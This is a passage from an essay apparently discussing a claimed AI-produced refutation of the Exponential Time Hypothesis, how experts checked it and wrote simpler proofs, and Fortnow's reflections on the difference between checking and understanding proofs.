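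In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement with the intended result, which no checker can do, and confirmed that the statement was correct for a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He also found that the algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input.

People then worked to understand the result. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. OpenAI arranged for three experts to study its proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had introduced the hypothesis in 1999. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

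The simpler proofs gave experts an independent reason to believe the result, but they were probably most valuable because people could learn from them. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and he had none. Like Beisbart's Susan, he had surveyed the whole argument and still did not understand it. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He also says he gave up on fully understanding some famous theorems, and trusts the authors and the people who have read the proofs.
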